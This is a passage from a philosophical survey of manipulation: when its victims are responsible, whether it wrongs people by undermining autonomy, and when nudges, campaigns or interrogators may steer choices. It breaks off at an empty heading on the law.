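De Marco and Cyr reply with cases in which the manipulators make mistakes or get lucky. In one, Sally kills a second neighbour, who saw her getting rid of the first one's body. The psychologists neither planned nor foresaw this second killing. In another, they meant to transform somebody else but had the wrong address. In a third, a beginner gets lucky and turns a kind woman, Nelida, into a killer, then botches the operation on everyone else. These women seem as innocent as the original Sally, but at least one of them is hard to excuse on each manipulator-focused view. On the bypassing view, all of them can be excused, though Ernie still can't be.

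An accident could change a person in the same way a manipulator would. Xiaofei Liu has argued that such cases favour views that focus on the manipulator, but De Marco concludes that they give supporters of bypassing no reason to switch.

Sally, then, seems to be excused mainly because of what happened to her mind, whoever or whatever caused it. But it still matters that she spent the afternoon carrying out somebody else's plan, while Natalie served nobody's purposes. If independence means not being subject to another's will, only Sally lost it, even if both deserve the same excuse.

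### Do people blame the victims of manipulation less?

Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, tested whether a third party's intention affects how much people blame someone who knows nothing about it. In their main story, a government destroys farm machinery and food stores, and the country goes hungry. A group of workers hear on the news that a nearby village has plenty of food, so they raid it and kill innocent people. Of the 78 participants, some read that the government had planned this to start a war, and the others that it had destroyed the food by mistake. The workers face the same situation either way. Participants' average agreement that the workers should be blamed was 5.32 when the shortage was a mistake and 4.35 when it was a plot.

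In a second study, with 334 people, the government always had a plot, but the workers raided either the village it had in mind or a different one. Blame averaged 3.89 when they raided the intended village and 4.27 when they raided the other. The difference is small, but it is striking that the choice of village affected blame at all.

Phillips and Shaw tested whether readers blamed the person less only because they imagined a worse famine when the government had planned it. They gave each of 300 people one of four stories and asked some of them how far the *situation* had caused the crime. The answers didn't differ reliably between the planned and accidental versions. But readers of the planned version blamed the person less (4.20 against 5.15) and agreed more that the third party had *made* the person do it (5.27 against 3.51).

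Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tried to find out which feature of manipulation has this effect. They ran seven experiments with 480 people each. In one story, a tourist on a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes him desperate to kill someone, so he knocks a table into a man, who dies. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman knocks the table over because he would rather kill someone than be scalded. Across six such stories, the person in the businessman's position averaged 3.52 on a seven-point scale combining responsibility, blame, free will and causation when someone had manipulated him, and 5.74 when something non-human had prompted him to act.

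The later experiments added the differences between pigeon and tourist one at a time. It made no significant difference whether the first cause was a human being, acted intentionally, or foresaw the effect on the second person. Ratings of the second person fell slightly, from 4.93 to 4.53, when the first person intended him to act as he did. When the second person meant to kill, his ratings fell from 5.44 to 4.87 if the first person also wanted the death. By far the largest drop, from 5.42 to 3.63, came when the manipulator used something like the drug to bypass the second person's normal thinking instead of changing his surroundings.

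Even the two small drops may have little to do with control. Murray and Lombrozo found that the second person's intentions also affected how much responsibility people assigned to the first, even though the second person could not have controlled what the first had already done. The manipulator's effect on judgements of his victim was clearly larger than the victim's effect on judgements of the manipulator only in the experiments with bypassing.

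These results suggest that people care much more about what happened to someone's mind than about whether anyone planned it. But De Marco and Cyr notice that the pill and the nut differ in how much they change the businessman, as well as in whether anyone meant to manipulate him. No version has the pill fall into the coffee by accident, which would make his case more like Natalie's. The nearest evidence is a 2013 study by Adam Feltz, described by Murray and Lombrozo, in which a brain tumour reduced people's judgements of responsibility significantly less than an intentional manipulator did. So an agent's involvement probably has some effect of its own on blame, even if the damage to the victim's mind has a larger one.

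### Depending on others without being under their control

Other agents can threaten autonomy, but philosophers who defend *relational autonomy* think people become autonomous only through other people, so hermits would not be the most autonomous people. Children learn to reason by talking with adults, and they learn to trust their own judgement partly because others take it seriously. Many options also depend on other people. Raz observes that someone can design buildings regularly without being an architect, because being one requires a society that recognises the profession. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) argues that his account is more relational than others may have appreciated.

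This is a good objection to anyone who thinks independence means not needing others, but not to Raz, Pettit or Garnett, who think it means not being under others' control. Garnett grants that a hermit is hard to control, but thinks he gives up far too much love and friendship for that, and overlooks how the right relationships can make people harder to control.

A patient who depends on her surgeon for her life can still be independent of him if she is free to refuse the operation or find another surgeon, and would approve of all his methods and aims if she knew them. The violent husband's wife may need him less than the patient needs her surgeon, but she can't reasonably refuse him anything.

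Children can't reasonably refuse their parents much either, and Garnett accepts that everyone is to some extent subject to the wills of those who raised them. He compares two schools that both teach pupils what the teachers believe to be true and good. One also teaches them to question it, and the other makes sure they never learn how. Graduates of the first school revise many of the beliefs they were given. Even the beliefs they keep are less under their teachers' control, because the teachers made keeping them only fairly likely. Dependence in childhood seems compatible with later independence if the child's upbringing provides the means to outgrow it.

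A harder case is someone who has no confidence in her own judgement but whose friends happen to guide her only in ways she would approve of. Garnett says that she still lacks autonomy, even though nobody is subjecting her to a foreign will, because someone like Gregory could easily take her friends' place. She may be better off than a suspicious person who trusts no one, but she will need good judgement to tell a new friend from someone like him, and she doesn't trust herself to have it.

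People can also choose to depend on someone. A woman may knowingly move to a country where the law puts wives under their husbands' authority. Garnett thinks her choice can be fully autonomous even though the life she chooses is less so. A monk who lets his abbot plan his day is in a better position, as long as he can still leave the monastery.

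## Is manipulation wrong because it undermines autonomy?

A monk has agreed to let his abbot plan his day, but Janice never agreed to let her father settle her holiday plans by making her feel guilty. This suggests a simple explanation of what Mike did wrong, which many philosophers defend and many others take for granted, especially when they discuss medical consent:

1. There is always a moral reason not to undermine another person's autonomy.
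2. Manipulation undermines its target's autonomy.
3. So there is always a moral reason against manipulation. In other words, it is pro tanto wrong.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and most critics attack the second premise. But even if both premises are true, the argument shows only that autonomy gives us *one* reason not to manipulate people. Those who say that manipulation is wrong *because* it undermines autonomy often mean the stronger claim that manipulation wouldn't be wrong at all if it left autonomy intact.

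### Buss's two objections

In a 2005 paper, Sarah Buss argued that our duty not to manipulate or deceive one another has fairly little to do with the value of autonomy. Her first objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that manipulators don't take away their targets' ability to choose, and usually rely on it. Mike's guilt trip would be pointless if Janice couldn't cancel her holiday, and Janice herself thinks the matter over and cancels. According to Buss, if Janice still makes her own choice, she hasn't lost her autonomy.

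Defenders of the argument can reply that autonomy takes more than the ability to choose. People also want to achieve the ends they have chosen, and false beliefs make this harder. Othello can still deliberate after Iago has lied to him, but because he believes the lies, he kills the wife he would otherwise have protected. He seems less in charge of his life than he was before. Pressure might also reduce autonomy, even when it is too weak to count as coercion.

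This reply doesn't distinguish manipulation from honest mistakes, which can have the same effect. If a loyal friend had misread the evidence and sincerely told Othello that his wife was unfaithful, Othello would have been just as badly placed to achieve his ends. Plausibly, only Iago did wrong because only he caused the loss on purpose, but this doesn't explain what is wrong with guilt trips in which the target believes nothing false.

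A better reply is that autonomy includes independence. If Janice's autonomy partly consists in not being subject to her father's will, she can lose some of it while making the choice herself. Raz's version of independence excludes manipulation by definition, so it can't explain what manipulation does to people. Garnett's version is more informative because it depends on whether the target would endorse what the influencer is doing if she knew about it. Janice doesn't endorse what Mike is doing to her, even though she gives in.

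Buss's second objection is that an autonomous person, who wants to run her own life, need not reject all manipulation, because manipulation and deception are everywhere in human life and are often "quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is courtship. Suppose a man makes sure he is in the library whenever a certain woman studies there, and waits a day before answering her messages so as not to seem too keen. She might be charmed to find this out later, and would probably have been less charmed by a balanced list of reasons to go out with him. Cohen argues more broadly that people constantly use non-rational influence to calm each other's insecurities and get through awkward conversations. He finds it implausible that something so important to cooperation is inherently bad.

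The obvious reply is that manipulation isn't wrong when it is of a kind an autonomous person would accept. The woman might not mind about the library, but she would mind a great deal if the man had pretended to share her religion. Garnett's test explains the difference, since she would endorse one tactic but not the other. This seems right, but it weakens the original argument. If the man in the library is manipulating her without undermining her autonomy, the second premise isn't true of all manipulation, and the argument no longer shows that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong. Its defenders must either settle for a presumption against manipulation or deny that he is manipulating her.

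### Helping Tonya keep her resolution

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a case in which manipulation seems to *support* the target's autonomy. After careful thought, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner. Now she is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Suppose he does this by falsely telling her that her former partner is already living with someone else.

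Most people would probably say that Irving did the right thing. But it also seems that, like the interrogator looking for the bomb, he should have used an honest method if he could. This second judgement is hard to explain if manipulation is wrong only when and because it undermines autonomy, since Irving was helping Tonya carry out her own autonomous decision.

One option is to deny that there was anything wrong with what he did. Another is to say that he reduced Tonya's autonomy for an evening to protect it for years. The loss that evening would explain why an honest method would have been better, and the later gain would explain why he was right to act anyway. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks we shouldn't undermine a person's autonomy even to give her more of it later.

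It is also unclear what Tonya loses that evening. If autonomy is the ability to achieve the ends one has chosen, she loses nothing, because the false belief helps her achieve hers. If autonomy includes independence, the answer depends on her attitude to Irving's method. If she told him when she left, "Don't let me go back, whatever it takes," he resembles the hypnotist whom a smoker hires to help her quit, and he isn't subjecting her to his will. But if she never asked for this and would be furious to learn that he had lied, he is, even though he wants the same thing she does. She would have good reason to be furious if her partner also used to control her by lying.

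Irving also needs to know whether Tonya is tempted or has changed her mind, which may be hard to tell from the outside. If she has sincerely reconsidered, he is no longer helping her keep her resolution, because she no longer has one.

### Turning people's judgement against them

Other philosophers think manipulation is wrong because of how the manipulator treats the target, not because it leaves her with less autonomy. Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal ...". On this view, he treats a person as a device to operate. The idea owes a lot to Kant, who thought we must never treat people merely as means. But some readings of Kant suggest that respecting people requires us to influence them only by unemotional argument. That would make it disrespectful to appeal to anyone's emotions, which is hard to believe.

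In *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), Massimo Renzo defends a Kantian account that avoids this problem. On his view, manipulators get people to fail to do what they have reason to do, or to do it for the wrong reason. The target then carries out the manipulator's plan through her own deliberation. Her agency, in Renzo's words, is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself".

A passenger on a crowded train could get a man's seat by dragging him out of it. She could also tell him, falsely, that the train doesn't stop at his station, so that he hurries off. Either way she wrongs him, but dragging him out takes only her own strength. When she lies, she uses his wish to get home and his judgement about how to get there to serve her purpose instead of his.

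If Renzo is right, Buss's first objection is much weaker. He agrees with her that the target still makes a choice, but he thinks this is part of what makes manipulation wrong, because the manipulator depends on that choice. His account also explains why a small guilt trip can be wrong even if it hardly affects the target's ability to run her life.

Manipulation for the target's own good seems to be a problem for the account, because Irving wants Tonya to achieve *her* goal and so doesn't seem to be using her for his own ends. Renzo answers that such a manipulator is "still imposing [his] end" on the other person. Irving's end is that Tonya should achieve her goal, and he doesn't leave her free to decide whether or how to pursue it. His lie also gets her to do the right thing for the wrong reason. She stays away from her former partner because she thinks he has found someone else, when the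 reason to stay away is that he abused her. If she later hears that he is single, she may see no reason to resist going back to him out of loneliness.

But an honest friend, like Irving, would want Tonya to stay away, and would rely on her ability to respond to reasons when reminding her of what her partner had done. So getting what one wants through someone else's judgement can't be wrong in itself, or all persuasion would be wrong. Irving, unlike the friend, makes Tonya's judgement work worse. Renzo's account therefore depends on a clear idea of what it is to respond badly to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there are many kinds of reasons, including moral and prudential ones, and that the reasons a person has can differ from those she thinks she has. After the lie, Tonya responds well to the reasons she thinks she has.

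Renzo's explanation also doesn't cover every influence that people call manipulation. The imaginary "Drink Coke" advertisement doesn't use anyone's deliberation, so if it wrongs the audience, it must do so in some other way.

### Harm, ignorance and mistakes

An account based on harm would need less Kantian theory, but it can't fully explain why manipulation is wrong. Manipulation often harms people, and that makes it worse. It can keep them in abusive relationships or lead them into exploitative contracts, and on a large scale it may weaken democratic institutions. But if harm to the target were the only thing wrong with manipulation, successfully manipulating someone for their own good could never be even slightly wrong. Evidence that a healthy-eating nudge improved people's health would then settle any worry that it was manipulative. Few philosophers, if any, accept this.

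Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, argues that people who care about dignity and people who care about welfare should both oppose manipulation, but on different grounds. His welfare argument is more subtle: manipulation takes a choice away from the person whose life it affects and gives it to an outsider, who probably lacks important information. Janice knows how long she has looked forward to Brazil, how careful she is when she travels and what she would do with the money otherwise, while Mike knows mainly that he is worried. Sunstein thinks that lies and paternalistic coercion are objectionable for the same reason.

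This is a good argument against manipulation by well-meaning people who think they know best, since they often don't. It is less relevant to a swindler, who isn't trying to choose well for his victim and would take her money even if he knew everything about her life. The argument also allows exceptions when the influencer does know better. On a lonely evening, Irving may remember more clearly than Tonya why she left. In such cases, the welfare argument gives us no reason to prefer an honest method, unless we expect people like Irving to misjudge how much they know. It therefore seems to justify a general rule against manipulation better than it explains why a particular act wrongs someone.

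Noggle argues that manipulation is bad because the mistakes it induces are bad, and this explanation applies even when the manipulator knows best. Irving gives Tonya a false belief, which is bad, but her safety matters more. So Noggle can easily explain why Irving was right to act and why an honest method would have been better.

It is less clear that he can explain why people feel *violated* when they discover that someone has manipulated them. Imagine that Irving had said nothing, and Tonya had misread a message and concluded that her former partner was living with someone else. She would have made the same mistake, but she would probably feel only foolish on discovering it, whereas she would feel betrayed on learning that Irving had made the story up.

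Noggle could reply that it is worse to cause something bad on purpose than to let it happen. A bruise from a table hurts as much as one from a fist, but people resent only the punch. This is a fair point, but a punch is wrong for more reasons than the bruise it leaves, and deliberately inducing a mistake likewise seems wrong for more reasons than the mistake itself. Many mistakes also have no moral importance, such as misremembering the capital of Australia. Cohen's criticism of the Mistake Account is part of a debate with Noggle that De Marco and Davies introduced in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this criticism with the doubt that mistakes are bad in the right way to explain what is bad about manipulation.

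### Is the wrong always something else?

Sophie Gibert bases her theory in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023) on the idea that when people feel violated, it is natural to ask which of their rights someone has violated. In the paper's introduction, reprinted in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), she denies that manipulating people is wrong when and because it prevents them from acting autonomously, or because of what it does to their reasoning. On her *Reductive View*, wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right against interference.

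People sometimes call these rights "autonomy rights", but Gibert says they aren't rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. For example, a stranger who naps in your bed while you are out infringes one of your rights, but you are still just as able to run your life.

Gibert's argument relies on cases where one person makes another's reasoning worse without, in her view, wronging him even slightly. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) describes several. A negotiator plays on the other party's ego. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing it safe, so that he tries risky moves and fails. A saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first, so that he will pay more for a tie. If none of these people does anything wrong, making someone's reasoning worse isn't enough to make manipulation wrong.

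Gibert thinks the negotiator *would* do wrong if she dredged up sensitive information about the man to make him too ashamed to bargain well. That would also make his reasoning worse, so something else must explain the difference, and Gibert thinks it is his other rights.

To defend this view, Gibert has to find a suitable right in every case of wrongful manipulation. We must also have independent reason to believe in these rights, or she could explain any case by inventing a right. In one case she discusses, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue doesn't like him. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of these rights, and a theory that forbade misleading people but permitted manipulating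 them would be remarkable.

High-pressure selling creates a similar difficulty. A talk listed in the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Abstracts SAP Annual Conference 2026* (2026) argues, like Gibert, that it isn't always wrong to bypass people's reasoning or make it worse, at least if they have adequate defences. But it also argues that some manipulative selling is wrong without being deceptive, coercive or harmful, because it violates a right to mental integrity. This right protects people from intrusions into their minds that neither their consent nor social convention authorises. Gibert could add it to her list, but it is so close to a right against manipulation that her theory would then hardly reduce the wrong of manipulation to anything else.

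Renzo also criticises the Reductive View in *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025). His own account implies that no further right is needed, because turning someone's judgement against them is already a way of using them. But the basketball player does this too when she exploits her opponent's pride, so anyone who accepts Renzo's account has to explain why her opponent has no complaint.

### What the players agreed to

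Parmer offers such an explanation in his reply to Gibert. He argues that manipulation is *wrong by default*, meaning that it is wrong unless a special justification outweighs or cancels the objection to it. Knocking people unconscious is wrong by default, but boxers may do it to each other in the ring. Similarly, people who play basketball give up their claim not to be manipulated by their opponents, for the sake of the pleasure and skill that such games make possible.

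He also doubts that all of Gibert's cases are as innocent as she thinks. Some writers on negotiation think the parties should work towards an agreement that suits both and shouldn't bluff or mislead each other. American judges may exclude relevant evidence that is likely to mislead a jury, and rugby referees can penalise a player for faking an injury. People at least disagree about how much manipulation is acceptable in these settings, so Gibert can't simply rely on the intuition that there is nothing wrong with it.

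In another of Gibert's cases, a police negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. She observes that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology. Parmer replies that nobody owes him an apology for arresting him either, yet seizing someone and locking him up is normally a serious wrong.

Gibert anticipates the idea that players and negotiators give up their right not to have their reasoning made worse. If they did, she argues, *every* way of making it worse would be permissible, including shaming a man with his past. Parmer answers that people often give up one right without giving up others. Someone who invites a guest into her house, for example, hasn't given him permission to smash the furniture. So the shamed negotiator can still complain that his opponent violated his privacy, even though he can't complain of manipulation.

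This answer is convincing for boxing and basketball, where the players know roughly what they are agreeing to, but less so for shops. Parmer says he would treat sales like negotiations, but a man who goes into a shop to buy a tie hasn't obviously agreed to a contest. Perhaps customers expect tricks like being shown the suits first, or perhaps this trick is slightly wrong but too trivial for anyone to mind.

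Parmer's comparison with boxing shows only that Gibert's cases are *compatible* with the view that manipulation is wrong by default. To decide between the two views, we need a case that involves no game or negotiation, and no lie, threat or breach of privacy. Mike's guilt trip is one, if we suppose that he and his wife really will be sick with fear. Suppose also that the holiday would have gone badly, so Janice is better off at home. She can still complain that he spent a weekend working on her guilt to get his way. But it is hard to say which other right he infringed, since he is allowed to visit his daughter and tell her that he is afraid. The only plausible candidate is a right not to have one's feelings worked on like that, which is itself a right against manipulation.

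If Gibert denied that Mike wrongs Janice at all, she would have to explain, as Parmer points out, why so many people are mistaken when they complain that someone is manipulating them.

Independence explains Janice's complaint better, because Mike gets his way by a method she doesn't endorse. Renzo can add that Mike uses her own conscience to do it. Neither explanation requires her to be harmed or to lose her ability to choose. But both need something like Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. The basketball player's opponent joined a contest in which each side tries to spoil the other's judgement, and he is free to taunt her back, but Janice has no such arrangement with her father.

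## When may one agent steer another's choices?

A lack of consent can't by itself make manipulation impermissible. Janice never agreed to let her father use her guilt to influence her, but the bomber in custody never agreed to be manipulated either, and most people think her interrogator may do it. Comparing the bomber's case with two gentler ones, a bluff in poker and a host who calms a nervous guest, helps show what else matters.

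### The bomber, the bluff and the nervous guest

On the strictest view, manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this view to Kant's notorious claim that lying is always wrong, and describes it as just as unappealing. It would require an interrogator to let a bomb explode rather than flatter the bomber into revealing where it is.

If manipulation is only pro tanto wrong, the lives at stake can justify manipulating the bomber, and perhaps his evil purpose helps justify it too. The view is less plausible for poker, where it implies that a player always has some moral reason not to bluff, and so ought not to if she could win as easily without it. But the other players expect her to bluff, and would be puzzled if she apologised for it afterwards.

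Marcia Baron argues that there is a presumption against manipulation, which some situations cancel and others only outweigh. The rules of poker cancel it, so a bluffer needs no excuse. In the bomb case, the presumption still applies but is outweighed.

Baron also treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, a tendency to influence other people too much or in the wrong ways. People can have the opposite vice, for instance if they let a friend drive home drunk because they don't like to interfere.

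A guest arrives at a dinner where he knows nobody and hovers by the door. Telling him he has no reason to be nervous would make him more nervous. The host has noticed that he relaxes when he has something to do, so she asks him to open the wine, though she could easily do it herself. Cohen counts this kind of influence as manipulation and sees nothing wrong with it. He thinks manipulation is not even typically bad, and that it seems bad only because the most extreme examples are.

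Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that no feature that could make manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also repeats his point that cooperation depends on manipulation, which he calls a "social lubricant" that works where argument would fail or backfire.

The first argument works only if some manipulation has none of the bad features. If some manipulation deceived people and the rest exploited them, all of it could be wrong without having any one fault in common. The guest seems to be the case Cohen needs. The host doesn't lie to him or take anything from him, and the guest would probably be grateful if he found out. This is a good reason to reject the view that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, but Baron can accept this and say that ordinary kindness cancels the presumption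 here, much as the rules do in poker.

Baron and Cohen still disagree partly about what counts as manipulation. Most manipulation is harmless if the word covers every tactful remark, but not if it covers only influence that people would complain about. A presumption against manipulation is still useful in practice, because manipulators are poor judges of when they deserve an exception. A host may feel that she is being kind whether she calms her guest so that he enjoys the evening or so that he will invest in her company.

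In *On Manipulation in Politics*, Cohen (2025) extends his defence to public life. He thinks some manipulation is legitimate in mobilising citizens, negotiating and governing, and sometimes necessary to get people to take in political information at all. For example, a campaigner might open a dull but important talk on pensions with a frightening story. This case is more doubtful than that of the guest, because the campaigner usually wants something from her audience, and most of them will never be in a position to find out what she did and object.

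### The surgeon and the cafeteria

Nudgers fall between the host and the interrogator because they usually mean well but often steer strangers. A nudge steers choices by deliberately changing how options are presented, without removing any option or adding large costs. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the idea. The two standard examples are a surgeon who says that 90 per cent of patients survive rather than that 10 per cent die, and a cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level and cake somewhere less obvious.

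Some nudges mainly inform people. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, don't think nutrition labels are manipulative, because labels encourage shoppers to slow down and think. They find it plausible that the cafeteria's arrangement of food is manipulative, since it relies on a bias and is meant to work outside people's awareness, but they say it may still be justified if it does enough good. Even labels steer shoppers a little, because they draw attention to health and away from taste.

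Neil Levy defends nudges by arguing that they do give people reasons, as the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas reports in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*. This is somewhat plausible in the surgeon's case. A patient who hears the surgeon stress survival might reasonably infer that she recommends the operation, and a surgeon's recommendation is a good reason to have one. But the same words would work just as well for a surgeon who wanted to fill an empty operating theatre. A surgeon who wants to recommend the operation can say so, and then the patient can ask her why.

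### "Some framing is unavoidable"

A more common defence is that some influence is unavoidable. The surgeon must give the figure as survivals or as deaths, and if she gives both, one has to come first. The cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. On this view, it therefore can't be manipulative to choose the influence that does people good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. He notices a rival for the job standing near the door and bumps him onto the platform just as the door closes. Somebody was going to bump into the rival anyway, but that doesn't excuse bumping him on purpose.

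This refutes the defence as it stands, but the cases differ in two ways. The passenger is harming his rival, while the surgeon is trying to help her patient. The passenger could also have stood still, and then nobody would have steered the rival. The surgeon has no such option, because once she knows how patients react, she can foresee the effect of any wording she picks. So we can't reasonably blame her merely for influencing the patient. But we can still ask whether she chose those words to help him understand his chances or to get him to sign.

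Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, states the defence more carefully and then tests it on a stranger case. The defence has two premises:

1. A nudge influences people only in ways in which something would have influenced them anyway.
2. An intervention that does only this doesn't wrong them.

It follows that the nudge doesn't wrong them. Douglas notes two differences between a nudge and the influences it replaces. Those influences are often accidental, whereas somebody intends the nudge, and the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object that such "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". A nudge also usually pushes in a different direction, since otherwise it would be pointless. Defenders of the first premise have to say that neither difference matters morally, at least in typical cases.

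Now suppose the cafeteria staff spray a safe drug into the air that gives customers a mild desire for vegetables. Most people think this wrongs the customers. But chemistry was already influencing what they wanted for lunch. Their thirst, for example, depends on a hormone, and indirectly on how much salt they have eaten. The spray replaces some accidental chemical influences with an intended one that has a different effect, just as the nudge replaces one arrangement of food with another. So if the defence justifies the nudge, it seems to justify the spray as well.

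One could reply that the drug would feel stronger than an ordinary appetite. Douglas answers that we can imagine a weaker drug, and that nudges also differ a little in strength from what they replace. A better reply is that the spray interferes with people's bodies and the fruit doesn't. But Douglas points out that the right to bodily integrity is usually thought to rest on something deeper, such as a person's authority over herself, which critics say nudges threaten.

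Defenders of nudges could accept the spray, admit that some ordinary nudges wrong people, or keep looking for a difference between the two. They could also insist that there is one, which Douglas finds unsatisfying. It seems best to give up the defence. The manager may still have a better case for the fruit, such as that customers can see all the food and wouldn't mind if she told them why the fruit was there.

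### What people with power over choices owe

Surgeons, employers and governments can influence many people who depend on them and can't easily check what they are doing, so we can reasonably expect more of them than of a dinner host. They might owe these people honesty about their purpose, an easy way to refuse, and a say in the method.

Honesty about purpose can be more or less specific. Douglas mentions a weak requirement that people know influences of this *type* are sometimes used. A government could meet it by announcing that some cafeterias arrange food to encourage healthy eating. But a customer who has heard the announcement may never think of it at lunch. She would learn much more from a sign beside the fruit, which would cost almost nothing. The surgeon can be even more honest by giving both figures and then saying which choice she recommends.

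People can easily refuse the fruit, since the cake is only a shelf away. A patient can also refuse the operation, but he can't resist the surgeon's framing if he hasn't noticed it. Making refusal easy therefore protects people much better when the influencer has also been honest.

Even the two together may not be enough. Suppose the government has announced that some cafeterias use the spray, and that anyone can ask the staff whether theirs does and eat elsewhere. Douglas finds it plausible that the spray still wrongs the customers who breathe it in. The missing condition seems to be their consent to the method. A patient who tells his surgeon, "Don't dwell on the risks, or I'll lose my nerve," has consented to a hopeful framing. Most patients haven't, but the surgeon can ask them how they would like to hear the figures.

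Requiring individual consent for every nudge would be excessive, since a shop can't ask every customer how to arrange every shelf. Consent seems to matter more when the influence is harder to notice and the choice is more important. By that standard, a shop that displays fruit prominently to encourage people to buy it needs little more than a sign saying so. But a surgeon who describes a dangerous operation in a way chosen to get the patient to sign the consent form has done something wrong, even if the patient survives and is glad to have had the operation.

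### Fighting manipulation with manipulation

California once paid for a television advertisement in which a glamorous man lights a cigarette as a beautiful woman approaches. The cigarette wilts, and she walks away. The voiceover says that researchers believe smoking is a leading cause of impotence. The advertisement plays on a common male fear, and it blurs the difference between a leading cause of impotence and a likely one. But tobacco companies had spent years portraying smoking as manly and sexy. In *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?*, which summarizes his 2017 paper, Wilkinson asks whether that helps justify the advertisement.

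He thinks it does, and contrasts the advertisement with a campaign that uses maternal guilt and selective evidence to promote breast screening. As far as he knows, nobody has been manipulating women into avoiding screening, so that campaign would introduce manipulation where there was none.

Countering manipulation can work in two ways. The anti-smoking advertisement might free smokers from the tobacco companies' influence, by showing them that there is another side to the story or by making them suspicious of everybody. Wilkinson calls this "de-manipulation", and it leaves people with more autonomy than they had. Or the advertisement might replace the companies' control with the advertiser's, if smokers quit because it has convinced them that smoking will make them impotent. Wilkinson argues that these smokers have lost no autonomy overall, since they were already under someone's control,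 and they are healthier.

He attaches several conditions to this second argument. De-manipulation must not have been possible. The campaign's methods must be no worse than the companies', so health officials may not tell an outright lie to counter a wordless cowboy advertisement. The health gain must also be worth more than what people give up for it, such as pleasure. And smokers might have seen through the companies without the officials' intervention, though Wilkinson doubts that anyone knows how often this happens. He also finds some appeal in the view that manipulating people is disrespectful even when it leaves them no less autonomous.

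Another difficulty with a television campaign is that everyone sees it. For a man who smokes because he likes it, and whom the cowboy never influenced, the campaign does not replace one manipulation with another. If it frightens him into quitting, his case is like that of the women in the screening campaign. Wilkinson's argument is therefore strongest when officials can reach mainly the people whom the companies have influenced.

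### Manipulation by the weak

Some manipulators, unlike health departments, have no other way to reach people. Patricia Greenspan observes that people often recommend manipulation to women in particular, at least "in a world where women cannot act openly to achieve their ends". Len Bowers suggests that manipulation by prisoners may be a normal response to prison, a quiet way of fighting back. Children, too, often have no other method that works.

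Suppose a woman's husband flies into a rage whenever he doesn't get what he wants. She would like to visit her sister, but he will refuse if she asks, so she tells him how peaceful the house would be without her and lets him think the visit was his idea. He seems to have no grounds for complaint. He has made honesty dangerous for her, and she is only taking back a decision about her own life that was never his to make.

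This defence depends on whom she manipulates and why. Being powerless in a marriage or a prison doesn't entitle anyone to manipulate people who have no part in it. A prisoner who manipulates a frightened cellmate to get his food can't claim to be resisting the prison. Even against the powerful, manipulation tends to leave the balance of power unchanged, so the wife who gets her weekend will have to manipulate her husband again next time.

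People with power can also misuse the accusation of manipulation. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe many sales practices as manipulative, and Sarah Skwire suspects this is because they think the resulting purchases are irrational. If experts assume that anyone who buys something the experts themselves wouldn't buy must be a victim, they may override choices that people made for themselves. Poorer people's choices are probably the most likely to be overridden. Basing the accusation on the seller's conduct rather than the customer's purchase makes this misuse less likely.

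### Rights against manipulation and mental interference

Sunstein proposes a legal right against only those forms of manipulation that governments should regulate. He applies it to areas such as deepfakes, artificial intelligence and "sludge", which means making something needlessly difficult to discourage people from doing it. For example, a company uses sludge when it makes customers phone during office hours to cancel a subscription. This right would presumably not apply to Mike, since few people want courts to judge guilt trips between fathers and daughters.

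In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas defends a moral right against mental interference, modelled on the right against interference with our bodies. A stranger who strokes a woman's neck on a packed train wrongs her even if he does no harm, and Douglas thinks interfering with someone's mind can also wrong them without harming them. He argues for the right partly from cases in which one person seems to wrong another by influencing her mind, and partly from self-ownership. If we own ourselves, we own our minds, and other people need our permission to interfere with them.

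The right protects people against some actions that significantly alter their mental states through processes that aren't sensitive to reasons. Secretly drugging someone is the clearest example, but Douglas thinks subliminal images and loot boxes (randomised rewards that some computer games use to keep people playing) can also infringe the right. It therefore easily covers the imaginary "Drink Coke" advertisement, but covers Iago less easily, because Othello's reasoning is sensitive to evidence and Iago gives him false evidence. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) presents mental interference as another category of influence alongside manipulation, coercion and persuasion.

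An interference may be more serious when the mental state it alters is more important. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short post about his book, Douglas imagines slipping a mood-lifting drug into a gloomy person's coffee. She cheers up, and over the following days she develops a passion for model trains. Douglas thinks the seriousness of the wrong depends on how important her gloom was, but he isn't sure whether her new passion matters too. The word "significantly" also makes the cafeteria case hard to judge. Moving fruit to eye level probably alters people's minds too little to infringe the right, but then a spray that causes only a mild desire for vegetables may not infringe it either.

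### Where the law draws the line

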